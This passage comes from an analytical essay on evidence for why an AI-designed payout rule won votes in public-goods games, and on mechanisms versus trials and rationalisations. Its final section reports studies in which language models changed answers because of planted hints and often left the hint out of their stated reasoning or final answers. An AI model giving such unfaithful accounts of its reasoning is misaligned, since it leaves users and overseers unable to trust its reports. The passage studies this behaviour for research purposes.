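| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 | 6.0 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 | 5.0 |
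| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 | 1.8 |

If sanctions deter free riding, people who are punished should contribute more in the next round. They did in all eight samples, by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 tokens for each punishment token they received. Passing this hoop test only mildly supports the claim, because people who give unusually little in one round tend to give more in the next anyway.

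The contributions are stronger evidence. Cooperative people choosing the sanctioning community can't explain much in Zurich, because 97% of people had joined it and they contributed almost everything they had. Without sanctions, contributions in such games usually fall over time. This comes close to a doubly decisive test of the general claim that sanctions can deter free riding. The replication is also highly independent of the learned rule, since it tested a different study and its data collection ended before Koster and colleagues published.

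The step from there to DeepMind's rule is less certain. In these experiments, players could take money away from a free rider, whereas DeepMind's rule can only withhold a payout. A tail with four coins who contributes nothing therefore keeps all four, while a tail who contributes one coin and gets almost nothing back ends the round with about three. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail who contributed one coin would get 2.1 coins back and end with 5.1 if the head contributed five of ten coins, Ann four of four and Ben two of four.

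The threshold therefore penalises a small contribution more than no contribution. It could lead a cautious player to drop to zero as easily as to rise to one half. It may also have affected few players, because Koster and colleagues report that in the first round most head players contributed none, half or all of their coins, and the threshold makes little difference to any of these choices. DeepMind's released data could show whether players who got almost nothing for a small contribution then gave more or less. If they mostly gave less, this causal link would fail.

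The sanctioning experiments may not apply everywhere, either. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against generalising to places with different cultural traditions, and cite Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) on antisocial punishment, in which people pay to punish those who contributed *more* than they did. This can't happen under the learned rule, because players have no power to punish anyone. But where people resent generous players, they might also dislike a rule that pays generous players especially well. We can't learn whether they would from DeepMind's votes, because all the participants were in the United Kingdom and the United States.

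### What it takes to keep the richest player

The head player's ten coins grow to 16 in the common fund. If a rule returns ten of them to the head, six remain each round, which is two for each tail player. Two coins are the whole endowment of a tail who starts with two, but only a fifth of the endowment of one who starts with ten. Keeping the head contributing should therefore matter most to the poorest tails.

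Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out when full cooperation can last in a repeated game with equal sharing. Each player *i* has an endowment *eᵢ* and a productivity *rᵢ*, the number by which the experimenters multiply that player's contributions. With *n* players and a probability *δ* of another round, everyone must satisfy

*δ* · (sum of *rⱼeⱼ* over the other players) / *n* ≥ (1 − *rᵢ*/*n*) · *eᵢ*

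The left side is what a player would lose if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what the player saves by contributing nothing this round. In DeepMind's game, where the head has ten coins and each of the three tails has *t* coins, the head satisfies the condition only if *δ* is at least 5/*t*. That is 1.25 with four-coin tails and 2.5 with two-coin tails. Since *δ* is a probability and can't exceed 1, the threat of losing the tails' contributions can't keep the head contributing in either case.

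The condition doesn't strictly apply to DeepMind's games, because they had a fixed number of rounds. But it puts the dividing line at tails with five coins, which is also where the head breaks even under the liberal egalitarian rule.

Hauser and colleagues tested their theory on 203 pairs of people who played online for at least 20 rounds. In the "misaligned" pairs, the richer player had 75 tokens and a productivity of 1.3, while the poorer had 25 tokens and a productivity of 1.9. The richer player would need a *δ* of about 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1, so the theory predicts that cooperation will fail, and it did break down quickly. The richer player often matched only the number of tokens that the poorer one gave. When the richer player was also more productive, most richer players matched the *fraction* of tokens that their partner gave, and these pairs gained the most.

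This study isn't fully independent, because Oliver Hauser also co-wrote the Democratic AI paper. A larger experiment has since supported the study's main result. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tested 16 versions of the game in person with more than 1,600 people, in groups of two or four. When returns rose in proportion to contributions, groups again gained most if the more productive players had the larger endowments.

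When the fund instead paid a fixed reward, and only if contributions reached a minimum total, unequal endowments lowered total payoffs regardless of who was more productive. Wang and colleagues think unequal players may disagree about how much each should give towards the minimum. The learned rule's threshold applies to each person's own contribution, so it might avoid that disagreement by setting an amount for each person. Still, results from games with smooth returns may not carry over to a rule with a jump at a threshold.

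These experiments support the idea that rich players withdraw when cooperation doesn't pay them, but they don't show that the learned rule paid the head enough to prevent this. If the learned rule did and the liberal egalitarian rule didn't, the learned rule's lead should have been largest where tails had two or four coins, but it won only 47.4% of the votes in those groups. That is close to a failed hoop test, although the evidence comes from DeepMind's own trial. Koster and colleagues also mention that the liberal egalitarian rule was optimal in their simulations when tails had two coins.

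Keeping the head player contributing therefore probably doesn't explain why the learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule. It better explains why the learned rule beat the rule trained on rational players, under which head players soon stopped contributing.

### Does the fund grow?

The fund grows only if people contribute more, and it is uncertain whether they did. Koster and colleagues plot group earnings under every rule, but they report a statistical test only between Democratic AI's rule and the rule trained on rational players. Anyone could use the released data to run the same test against the liberal egalitarian rule, the most important rival.

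The sanctioning experiments show that a fund can grow without making people richer. In Warsaw, members of the sanctioning community contributed 18.0 tokens each, compared with 2.4 in the other community, but sanctions used up five tokens per person and the difference in earnings was not significant. In Oxford, sanctions used up six tokens per person, and the result did not meet the earnings criterion either. The learned rule avoids this loss because it gives the coins it withholds from one player to the others, so if it does raise contributions, the players keep the whole gain.

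Contributions might also rise for a reason unrelated to incentives. If people are more willing to cooperate with equals, a rule that evens out incomes could raise contributions. *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital* (2023), a review of experiments, finds compelling evidence that inequality discourages cooperation. But Buckley and Croson describe two earlier experiments in which groups with unequal incomes contributed more, in games where the return on each extra token varied with the total. The review therefore gives this explanation only weak support, and the explanation can't account for the learned rule's success in groups whose endowments were equal from the start.

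### Whether people vote for sanctions or for money

In DeepMind's data, expected personal benefit was the best predictor of votes, but payouts could not explain all of the support for the learned rule.

The first-round choices in the replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues are useful outside evidence because people made them before anyone had earned anything. About 58% of the 1,008 participants chose the community with sanctions, which is weak evidence that people like sanctions for their own sake. We might put the chance of such a majority at 0.8 if they do and 0.5 if they care only about money, since a self-interested person could expect sanctions to make others contribute. That would multiply the odds of a real preference by 1.6. In the original experiment, however, only 37% chose sanctions at first, which is evidence against such a preference.

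By the final round, the share of people choosing the sanctioning community in the replication had risen to 85%. From the second round on, people saw the average earnings in both communities before they chose, and in most laboratories the sanctioning community earned more after the first five rounds. The rise is roughly what we would expect if people chose the community with higher earnings. It doesn't show that they disliked sanctions or were indifferent to them, but this rival explanation accounts for the rise without any further assumption.

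People may also disagree about which rule is fair. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) studied how people divide money they earned jointly, and found that some were strict egalitarians, some libertarians and some liberal egalitarians. DeepMind's baseline rules have the same three names. If its players were divided in the same way, they could have voted for the learned rule for different reasons, and no single preference would explain the result.

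The players at least had the information they needed to form an opinion about sanctions. After every round, Koster and colleagues showed them what each person would have received from an equal split beside what the referee had paid, so anyone could see a free rider lose money. If players had seen only their own payouts, it would have been hard to believe that they preferred sanctions on others, so the explanation passes this easy hoop test.

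### Removing the threshold

A generous reader might give three of the five links a probability of 0.9 each, and the other two, the head player's contributions and the reason for the votes, 0.6 each. If the links are independent, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.6², or about 0.26. DeepMind's data can show whether the head players kept contributing, so a new experiment should concentrate on why people voted as they did.

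The most useful experiment would compare the learned rule with copies that have no threshold. The experiment should give all four players ten coins, so that only the threshold and the steepness of the rewards can explain a win over the liberal egalitarian rule.

Suppose the players contribute ten, ten, five and two coins, so the pot is 43.2. This table's payouts under the original rule are invented, but they follow the published description.

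| Contribution | Original rule | Threshold removed | Threshold removed, experimenters pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the first copy, a player who contributes less than half gets back 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, and the others share what is left in the same proportions as before. The generous players therefore earn less. If they prefer the original, they may like the sanction or just the higher pay.

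In the second copy, the experimenters pay the difference, so the generous players get exactly what the original rule would have given them. If they still vote for the original, money in that round can't be the reason. An even split would favour the rival explanation. Small contributors will favour the copy, so the analysis should focus on people who contributed at least half in the practice rounds, before they had encountered either rule. The experiment would also test whether the threshold deters small contributions, which should become more common without it. If they do, the generous players will earn less in later rounds, and the analysis will have to allow for that.

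The experiment could be fairly small if it used equal endowments. In that condition, the learned rule won about 63% of votes against proportional payment. If the threshold accounts for all of that lead, about 115 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting its effect, or about 460 if each group of four votes as a bloc. An experiment across all endowments, where the learned rule led the liberal egalitarian rule by about four percentage points, would need between 1,200 and 4,900 votes.

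| Link | Best evidence from outside the simulator | Test and independence | Rival left standing | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative pay makes poorer players contribute | Buckley and Croson: poorer players gave a larger fraction without it | Straw in the wind, against; independent | Poorer players give a large fraction anyway | Pay by fraction or by the coin, with everything else the same |
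| Near-zero pay deters free riding | Lo Iacono and colleagues: sanctions sustained high contributions | Nearly doubly decisive for sanctions in general, much weaker for this rule; independent | Steep rewards are enough | The learned rule with its threshold removed |
| The head player keeps contributing | Hauser and colleagues and Wang and colleagues: cooperation by the rich depends on what it pays them | Hoop, passed in general; partly independent. DeepMind's votes come close to failing it | The head gives up where tails are poorest | Vary only the head's share, from below break-even to above it |
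| The fund grows | Lo Iacono and colleagues: higher contributions, though sanctions used up some of the gain | Hoop, passed for sanctions; independent | The rule divides the fund differently without enlarging it | Compare total contributions with and without the threshold |
| People vote for these features | Lo Iacono and colleagues: 58% chose sanctions before seeing any earnings | Straw in the wind, for; independent | People vote for whatever paid them more | Remove the threshold at the experimenters' expense |

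## Whether a known mechanism adds anything to a successful trial

Players in DeepMind's experiment gave the Democratic AI rule a majority of their votes, and that would be true even if every link in the explanation of its popularity were false. Many people in medicine and public policy would therefore say that a good randomised trial is enough, and that stories about causal mechanisms have a record of misleading people. Their opponents reply that a trial alone is weaker evidence than it looks, especially about whether the policy will work in a new place.

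### Convincing mechanisms that went with harm

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed likely that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so the first step of the mechanism was confirmed in every participant before the comparison began.

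Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The difference is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs should have prevented, caused 43 deaths among patients taking the drugs and 16 among those taking the placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs and wrote that they did not know what had caused the extra deaths.

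The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, or the drugs may have harmed the heart in another way that outweighed the benefit. Studying more carefully how well the drugs suppressed the beats would not have revealed either problem. An optimiser that scored treatments by counting extra beats would have ranked these drugs well above no treatment.

In a similar case from social policy, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme in the 1970s, later known as Scared Straight, in which they frightened visiting teenagers with accounts of prison life. The theory was that seeing what prison is like would deter teenagers from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 visitors had stayed law-abiding for three months, and more than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme.

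*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials with 946 young people. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of the teenagers who visited the prison committed new offences within six months, compared with 11% of those who did not visit. So 89% of the comparison group stayed out of trouble without any programme, which makes the documentary's 94% over three months look ordinary, though some of the teenagers in the trial had no record to begin with.

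Across the seven trials with usable figures, a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of teenagers would offend without a visit, that ratio implies that about 42% would offend with one. The New Jersey trial had a serious flaw, because three of the eleven participating agencies did not assign teenagers correctly. Excluding that trial lowers the ratio to 1.47, and the interval still lies above 1.

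In California the visits improved teenagers' attitudes on all eight measures, but police arrested 81% of the visitors within a year, compared with 67% of those who did not visit. A trial that measured only attitudes would have seemed to confirm the theory. Nobody knows why the visits do harm, because the trials did not measure the steps between a visit and later offending. One guess is that brutal presentations by prisoners provoke defiance, but a Michigan programme that had tours and no presentations produced one of the worst results. There, 43% of participants offended again, compared with 17% of those who did not take part.

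### Wanting both kinds of evidence

CAST and Scared Straight are good reasons not to accept a mechanism in place of a trial. The dispute here is over whether a trial is enough without a mechanism, and these cases don't show that it is.

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, proposed that causal claims about health need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. As Williamson (2019) restates the thesis in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, establishing that A causes B normally requires establishing that they are correlated after allowing for confounders, which are other variables correlated with both. It also requires establishing that some mechanism leading from A to B can account for the correlation. The thesis requires evidence that the mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details.

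Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, objected that doctors accepted aspirin and general anaesthesia without knowing how they worked. Williamson replies that trials can themselves provide evidence that some mechanism exists. If enough independent, well-run studies find a large effect in the same direction, and nothing else could plausibly produce it, there must be a mechanism, even if nobody can describe it. He adds that medical evidence very rarely meets these conditions.

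This reply defends the thesis but makes it less demanding than it first appears. Someone with several excellent trials needs no separate research into mechanisms to conclude that a treatment worked in those trials. The remaining disagreement is about weaker trials, and about how much weight to give other evidence when a trial exists. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that made trials the standard, usually gives other evidence very little weight. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms lowest.

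That ranking gives strange results at the extremes. In a tongue-in-cheek trial published in 2001, Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of patients who had been in an Israeli hospital between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, someone said a prayer for one group. That group had had shorter stays and shorter fevers, years before the prayer. Nobody should conclude that the prayer worked, because everything we know about causes counts against it. If a significant result had a probability of 0.8 if the prayer worked and 0.05 if it didn't, then by Bayes' rule it would multiply the odds that the prayer worked by 16, raising them from one in a million to only about one in 60,000.

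Evidence about mechanisms can also make a trial unnecessary. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply enough oxygen, and a machine can oxygenate their blood outside the body. Doctors understood well how the machine helped, and early studies without randomisation suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran a series of randomised trials, in which babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson thinks the earlier evidence was already sufficient. That seems right, but few social policies have such a large effect or a mechanism so easy to observe.

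### A policy that worked somewhere else

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a different argument, which applies even to a perfect trial. She and Jeremy Hardie point out in their 2012 book on evidence-based policy that a trial shows only that a policy worked for the people in the trial, at that place and time. To conclude that it will work somewhere else, we also need to know that it can play the same causal role there, and that the other things it depends on, which they call support factors, are present.

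Suppose a course in reading sonar raises a skipper's annual catch by ten tonnes if the boat has sonar, and does nothing otherwise. A flawless trial would find an average gain of eight tonnes in a bay where 80% of boats have sonar, but only two tonnes in a bay where 20% do. Neither trial would show how much the course would raise the average catch in the other bay.

Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton added in 2018 that even the first figure is less secure than people assume. Randomisation only ensures that differences between the groups cancel out on average over many repetitions, so in any single trial one group may by chance contain most of the skilful skippers.

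Cartwright and Hardie's best-known example is a nutrition project. In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began employing local health workers who weighed children, advised mothers on feeding them, and gave extra food to those who were growing poorly. According to a later evaluation, the project was responsible for most of an unprecedented fall in malnutrition. The project was a well-regarded success, though not a randomised trial, and the World Bank modelled a project in Bangladesh on it.

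According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), the project attracted large numbers of families, but its effect on nutrition was limited and well below target. For example, pregnant women in the project gained as much weight as the planners had hoped, but so did pregnant women in the comparison areas. *Maintaining Momentum to 2015*, a study of health and nutrition across the country, concluded that the project had played "a small role, if any" in the improvement in nutrition.

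The project was meant to teach mothers about nutrition so that they would feed their children better and the children would grow more. The advice increased knowledge: women who took full part in the project were 10% to 23% more likely to know a given piece of nutritional advice. Extra food also helped children, especially the most malnourished. But the step from knowledge to feeding failed, because women often did not do what they now knew to be right.

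Cartwright and Hardie attribute this to who controlled the food. Mothers in Tamil Nadu largely decided what their children ate, while in rural Bangladesh husbands often did the shopping and mothers-in-law were in charge of sharing out the food. The World Bank's evaluators also note that husbands and mothers-in-law often make these decisions. The project's appraisal document mentioned husbands once, mothers-in-law once and mothers 35 times.

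A competing explanation for the same failed link between knowledge and practice is that women lack resources, including time (White and Masset, 2007, *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*). Advising mothers-in-law would help if they were the obstacle, but would do little for a family with no money for eggs. Comparing families with and without a mother-in-law at home would help to tell the two explanations apart.

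Some of the failure had other causes. About 70% of the children who qualified for extra food did not receive it, so it could not have helped them however well the causal mechanism transferred. They missed out partly because the workers struggled to read the growth charts. When the evaluators tested ten workers, none recognised a chart that showed adequate growth. Also, 32% of the pregnant women who received food supplements shared them with someone else.

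### The argument from transfer

A few weeks of asking who buys and serves the food in Bangladeshi villages might have exposed the weak link. This suggests an argument for learning a policy's causal mechanism even after a successful trial:

1. In the first setting, the policy caused the result.
2. It did so through a particular causal mechanism.
3. The links of that mechanism also hold in the second setting.
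4. Nothing in the second setting cancels the effect.
5. The links will continue to hold when the policy is in force.

If all five premises are true, the policy should produce the result in the second setting too. Williamson defends similar reasoning in medicine, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Steel. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

*The policy caused the result in the first setting.* A trial's result may be due to chance, as Deaton and Cartwright warn, and its average may hide harm to some people. Repeating the trial addresses the first problem. The hidden differences between people matter less if the analysts go on to ask who has the support factors, because they would use the answer to predict who benefits.

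*It worked through a particular causal mechanism.* Howick and colleagues object that our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete. The philosopher Francesco Guala answers with the auctions used to sell oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, where experimenters drew conclusions from laboratory auctions without knowing every detail of how bidders think. Parts of a mechanism can stay unexplained if there are good reasons to believe they are alike in the laboratory and the real auctions. This is a fair answer for auctions, because bidders in both settings follow known rules and want to make money. It helps less with a surprising policy, because people who don't know why the policy works can't easily say which differences between two places matter.

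*The links also hold in the second setting.* Steel calls the main difficulty here the extrapolator's circle. To know that two places are alike in the ways that matter, we seem to need to know already whether the policy works in the second, which would make the first trial redundant. He proposes comparing the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, which doesn't require a trial in the new setting.

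Cancer researchers do this when they have evidence from animals but no studies of people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant, causes cancer in humans because it causes cancer in animals and the mechanism in humans is similar. It did not draw that conclusion about d-limonene, which causes tumours in male rats through a protein that only male rats have. The method can go wrong. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating of the chemical DEHP because the mechanism in rodents seemed irrelevant to people, and in 2011 it reversed the decision after researchers found further pathways.

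*Nothing cancels the effect.* In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in food damages the arteries of rabbits, and that the mechanism responsible also exists in humans. But rats fed cholesterol did not develop this damage, which suggests that some animals have a second mechanism that counteracts the first. Humans might have been like rats in this respect, so he had not shown that cholesterol in food damages human arteries. Howick and colleagues also point out that a drug can have opposite effects in different circumstances.

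Williamson replies that we need to understand mechanisms to explain such reversals, and that clinical studies are crucial for detecting them. The second point is a large concession, because analysts can only look for counteracting processes that somebody has thought of, while a trial measures the combined effect of all of them, including those nobody suspected. CAST is a warning about this premise, which is the least secure of the first four. A checked mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect a policy to transfer, but a new setting with high stakes still needs a pilot.

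### When people respond to the rule

People change their plans when a regulator changes its policy, whereas a rat's metabolism stays the same. For this reason, the economist Robert Lucas in 1976 criticised the use of equations fitted to past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the fitted numbers depended on the policy in force when people made their choices, so a change of policy would change the numbers too.

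Suppose a government occasionally sends households a payment, followed by smaller ones that halve every year. A household that wants to spread the benefit evenly over all future years will spend this share of the first payment in the year it arrives:

share spent = *r* / (1 + *r* − *ρ*)

Here *r* is the interest rate and *ρ* is each year's payment as a fraction of the previous year's. The results below use *r* = 5%.

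| Type of payment | *ρ* | Spent in the first year, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One year only | 0 | 5 cents |
| Halves every year | 0.5 | 9 cents |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 0.9 | 33 cents |
| Permanent | 1 | 1 dollar |

After decades of payments that halve, statisticians would have excellent evidence that households spend 9 cents of each dollar. If the government then made the payment permanent, the statisticians would predict 9 cents, but households would spend the full dollar. The regularity would disappear even though households planned in the same way as before.

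This is a strong argument for knowing causal mechanisms. A statistician who understood how the households planned could put the new value of *ρ* into the formula and predict the change. But the prediction could be wrong if households don't plan as the formula assumes. Families who are short of cash spend most of the money they receive, and others may not believe that a government's permanent payment will last. Lucas's criticism shows that fitted regularities can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that the theory behind a particular replacement is true.

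Running a trial solves part of the problem, since participants respond to the new rule itself, but they also know that the trial will end. In a one-year trial of the permanent payment, households would spend about 5 cents per dollar, so even a well-run trial would underestimate the effect of the real policy twentyfold. A small trial also can't show what happens to prices when everyone in the country has more to spend.

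### With only a simulator score

A policy that an optimiser has just found may not have been trialled. Its score depends on links that the modellers assumed or fitted, and Lucas's criticism applies to virtual players trained on old behaviour just as it does to fitted equations. Without a trial, checking those links against independent evidence is the main way to learn whether to trust the score.

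Checking a rule's mechanism is more useful for choosing which rules to trial than for deciding whether a rule works. Suppose 100 learned rules have beaten the best baseline rule in their simulators, and 20 of them would also beat it among real people. Suppose also that checking the links in each mechanism passes 90% of the rules that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. Then 18 good rules and 24 bad ones pass. A rule that passes has a 43% chance of succeeding in a trial, compared with 20% for one chosen at random, so the check makes much better use of a limited number of trials. But more than half of the rules with a well-supported mechanism would still fail.

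Sometimes a government has to act before anyone can run a trial, as in a pandemic. Williamson separates establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can be reasonable when acting would do little harm or delay would do a lot. A checked mechanism could make the difference in such a decision. It would be a poor basis for closing a healthy bay every fourth year, because the skippers would certainly lose a year's income and the harbour office has no need to hurry.

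### After a laboratory trial

DeepMind's trials with new players show that the learned rules did well in those games, and knowing why would add little to that claim. It might add some confidence in the narrowest result, the Democratic AI rule's lead of about four percentage points over the liberal egalitarian rule. That lead came from one experiment and is far from the large, repeated effect that Williamson would accept as evidence on its own.

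Knowing the mechanism is much more useful when someone proposes to use a rule outside the laboratory, because it shows which features of the game to look for in the new setting. The Democratic AI rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. In the game, the referee knew every endowment exactly. A town that tried to fund a park this way would have to know what each resident could afford, and some residents would have a reason to understate it.

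The surrogate rule from the common-pool game gives a more precise warning. Its weight on equal sharing, (*R*/200)²², depends on how close the pool is to its limit of 200 units, and excluded players get back in only when the pool is fairly full. A real fishery also has a limit, but nobody knows it exactly. Suppose the managers believe that it is 240 when it is really 200. Even when the pool is completely full, the weight is then

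(200/240)²² ≈ 0.018

and a player who returned nothing is offered 0.018 × 50, or about 0.9 units. That is less than the one unit a player needs in order to return anything, so this player never gets back in. An error of 20% in one estimate has turned a brief exclusion into a permanent one, as under the proportional rule that the surrogate beat.

The experiments could not have revealed this, because the computer always used the correct limit. Knowing only that the surrogate had raised earnings would give someone no particular reason to worry about the estimate, but if they thought it succeeded partly because of readmission, they would check the estimate first, even though Koster and colleagues never tested readmission separately.

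### After a field trial

Suppose the harbour office randomly picks twenty of forty similar inlets and closes them every fourth year, and after twelve years those inlets have clearly produced more fish than the others. The office can keep the closures there without knowing why they work. The result already reflects how skippers responded to closures they could predict, along with any side effects nobody had listed. If the favoured explanation predicted a smaller catch, the office should trust the trial over the explanation.

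Knowing why a policy works still matters when something changes. If closures work because skippers have no recent landings to copy, an electronic logbook that reminds them of their last open season could undo the benefit, but it would do no harm if closures work by protecting spawning fish. An office that knew only the trial result would have no reason to examine the logbook before handing it out, and might then take years to work out why catches had fallen.

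Without a known mechanism, the results of a failed trial are just as hard to apply to other cases. Prison officials have told Petrosino and colleagues that the evidence against Scared Straight does not apply to them because their programmes are different. Nobody can say which changes would remove the harm without knowing what causes it. Petrosino and colleagues respond that each jurisdiction should have to show how its programme differs from those in the trials, and then test it rigorously.

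## Telling a supporting explanation from a rationalisation

Prison officials who tell researchers that their own version of Scared Straight is different may be right, but they would probably say the same if they were wrong. That makes their explanation a rationalisation, meaning one that people would have offered, and found convincing, whether or not it was true. In terms of Bayes' rule,

P(offered and convincing if true) / P(offered and convincing if false) ≈ 1

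so hearing the explanation hardly changes the odds that it is true. If the harbour office would produce a persuasive account of its four-year closures 90% of the time when that account is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.06.

Under this definition, a speaker can offer a rationalisation sincerely, and it can be true by luck. The same explanation can be a rationalisation from one office and a finding from another, depending on what each office would have said if the facts had been different.

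An honest mistake differs from a rationalisation because it comes from a method that would usually have caught the error. Suppose the office checks the ages of a sample of fish to see whether a closure produced more young ones, and the sample happens to contain unusually many young fish. The office will draw the wrong conclusion, but it would have dropped the idea if the sample had been more typical.

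A true explanation can also be incomplete. The copying explanation leaves out the small contribution of spawning, but the office would still have withdrawn it if switching off the copying had made no difference. A summary, such as "the rule closes the bay every fourth year and lands 90 tonnes", contains no causal claim. Summaries become a problem when somebody presents them as causes, as in "the rule wins because it manages the stock better", which only repeats that the rule won.

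### Why success attracts weak explanations

Several explanations usually fit a policy that has worked. For example, the Democratic AI rule pays almost nothing for small contributions, and this already has three published explanations: punishment, reward and faster learning. If ten explanations fit a policy equally well and at most one can be true, an office that picks its favourite without other evidence has at most a 10% chance of being right.

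Stories also seem more credible when they resemble a known theory. Koster and colleagues, for example, liken their common-pool rule to generous tit-for-tat and to the Kuznets curve, a theory of how inequality changes as economies grow. Such comparisons can suggest what to test, but they aren't evidence, because almost any rule will resemble some theory. The four-year closure closely resembles the ancient practice of leaving a field fallow, and that resemblance would have led the office back to spawning, the wrong causal mechanism.

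Finally, people rarely explain policies that lost. Suppose a search produces 100 odd-looking rules, five of which beat the best baseline rule, and a writer can compose a convincing story for 80% of odd rules, good or bad. If the office asks only about the five winners, it gets four convincing stories and may conclude that the writer understands why those rules won. It never learns that the writer could have told equally convincing stories about 76 of the 95 losers.

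### Reasons for choices people never made

A card trick provides some of the clearest evidence that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After three of the choices, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked the participant why they had chosen it.

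Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting those who said later that something had been wrong, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Some of the reasons they gave could not have been the real ones, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few described the face they had originally preferred.

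Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. Certainty and detail are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true. The experiment doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false, and many of the explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other.

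The effect isn't limited to strangers' faces, which people may not think hard about. Hall et al. (2010) did the same with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half the time. An official who must defend a policy that an optimiser found is in a similar position, because she is giving reasons for a choice she didn't make.

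### The same picture from an untrained network

Automatic explanation methods can have the same weakness. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a photograph led a neural network to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and remade the maps. The random network has learned nothing, so if its map looks much the same, the original map can't have shown what the trained network had learned.

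*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the popular methods that failed because their maps did not depend on what the network had learned. It also describes a companion test, which checks whether the maps change when a network is trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels. A map can look convincing just because it traces the outlines of objects.

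*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's result depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different. If a photograph contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both outline it. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that randomising the network changed the maps a lot, as it should.

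An office can run the same check on explanations of policies by giving its analysts an untrained rule, or one trained in a simulator with scrambled data, and seeing whether they explain it the same way as the real one. As with the photographs, the comparison is fair only if the two rules should have different explanations.

### What moves a language model's answer

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any decision, so researchers have started to measure how often the stated reasons match what actually influenced the decision. A common method is to plant a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint.

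The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Classifying the same texts in a different way gave an overall rate of 82.6%. When the hint was a false claim that the model had picked the answer in an earlier conversation, only 35.5% of the texts acknowledged it.

Many users see only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Part of this gap may be because the questions asked only for a choice, which kept the answers short. Even so, people who read only the answers would usually not have learned what changed them.

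A model can also mention a factor that makes little difference. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers raised a probability in the description of a decision. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The rationales may still be accurate, because a model can consider a factor that isn't strong enough to change its decision. But readers who assumed the increase had determined the decision would often be wrong.

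Stated reasons are still useful if they help people predict what a model will do in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's decisions in similar cases, with and without the explanation. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

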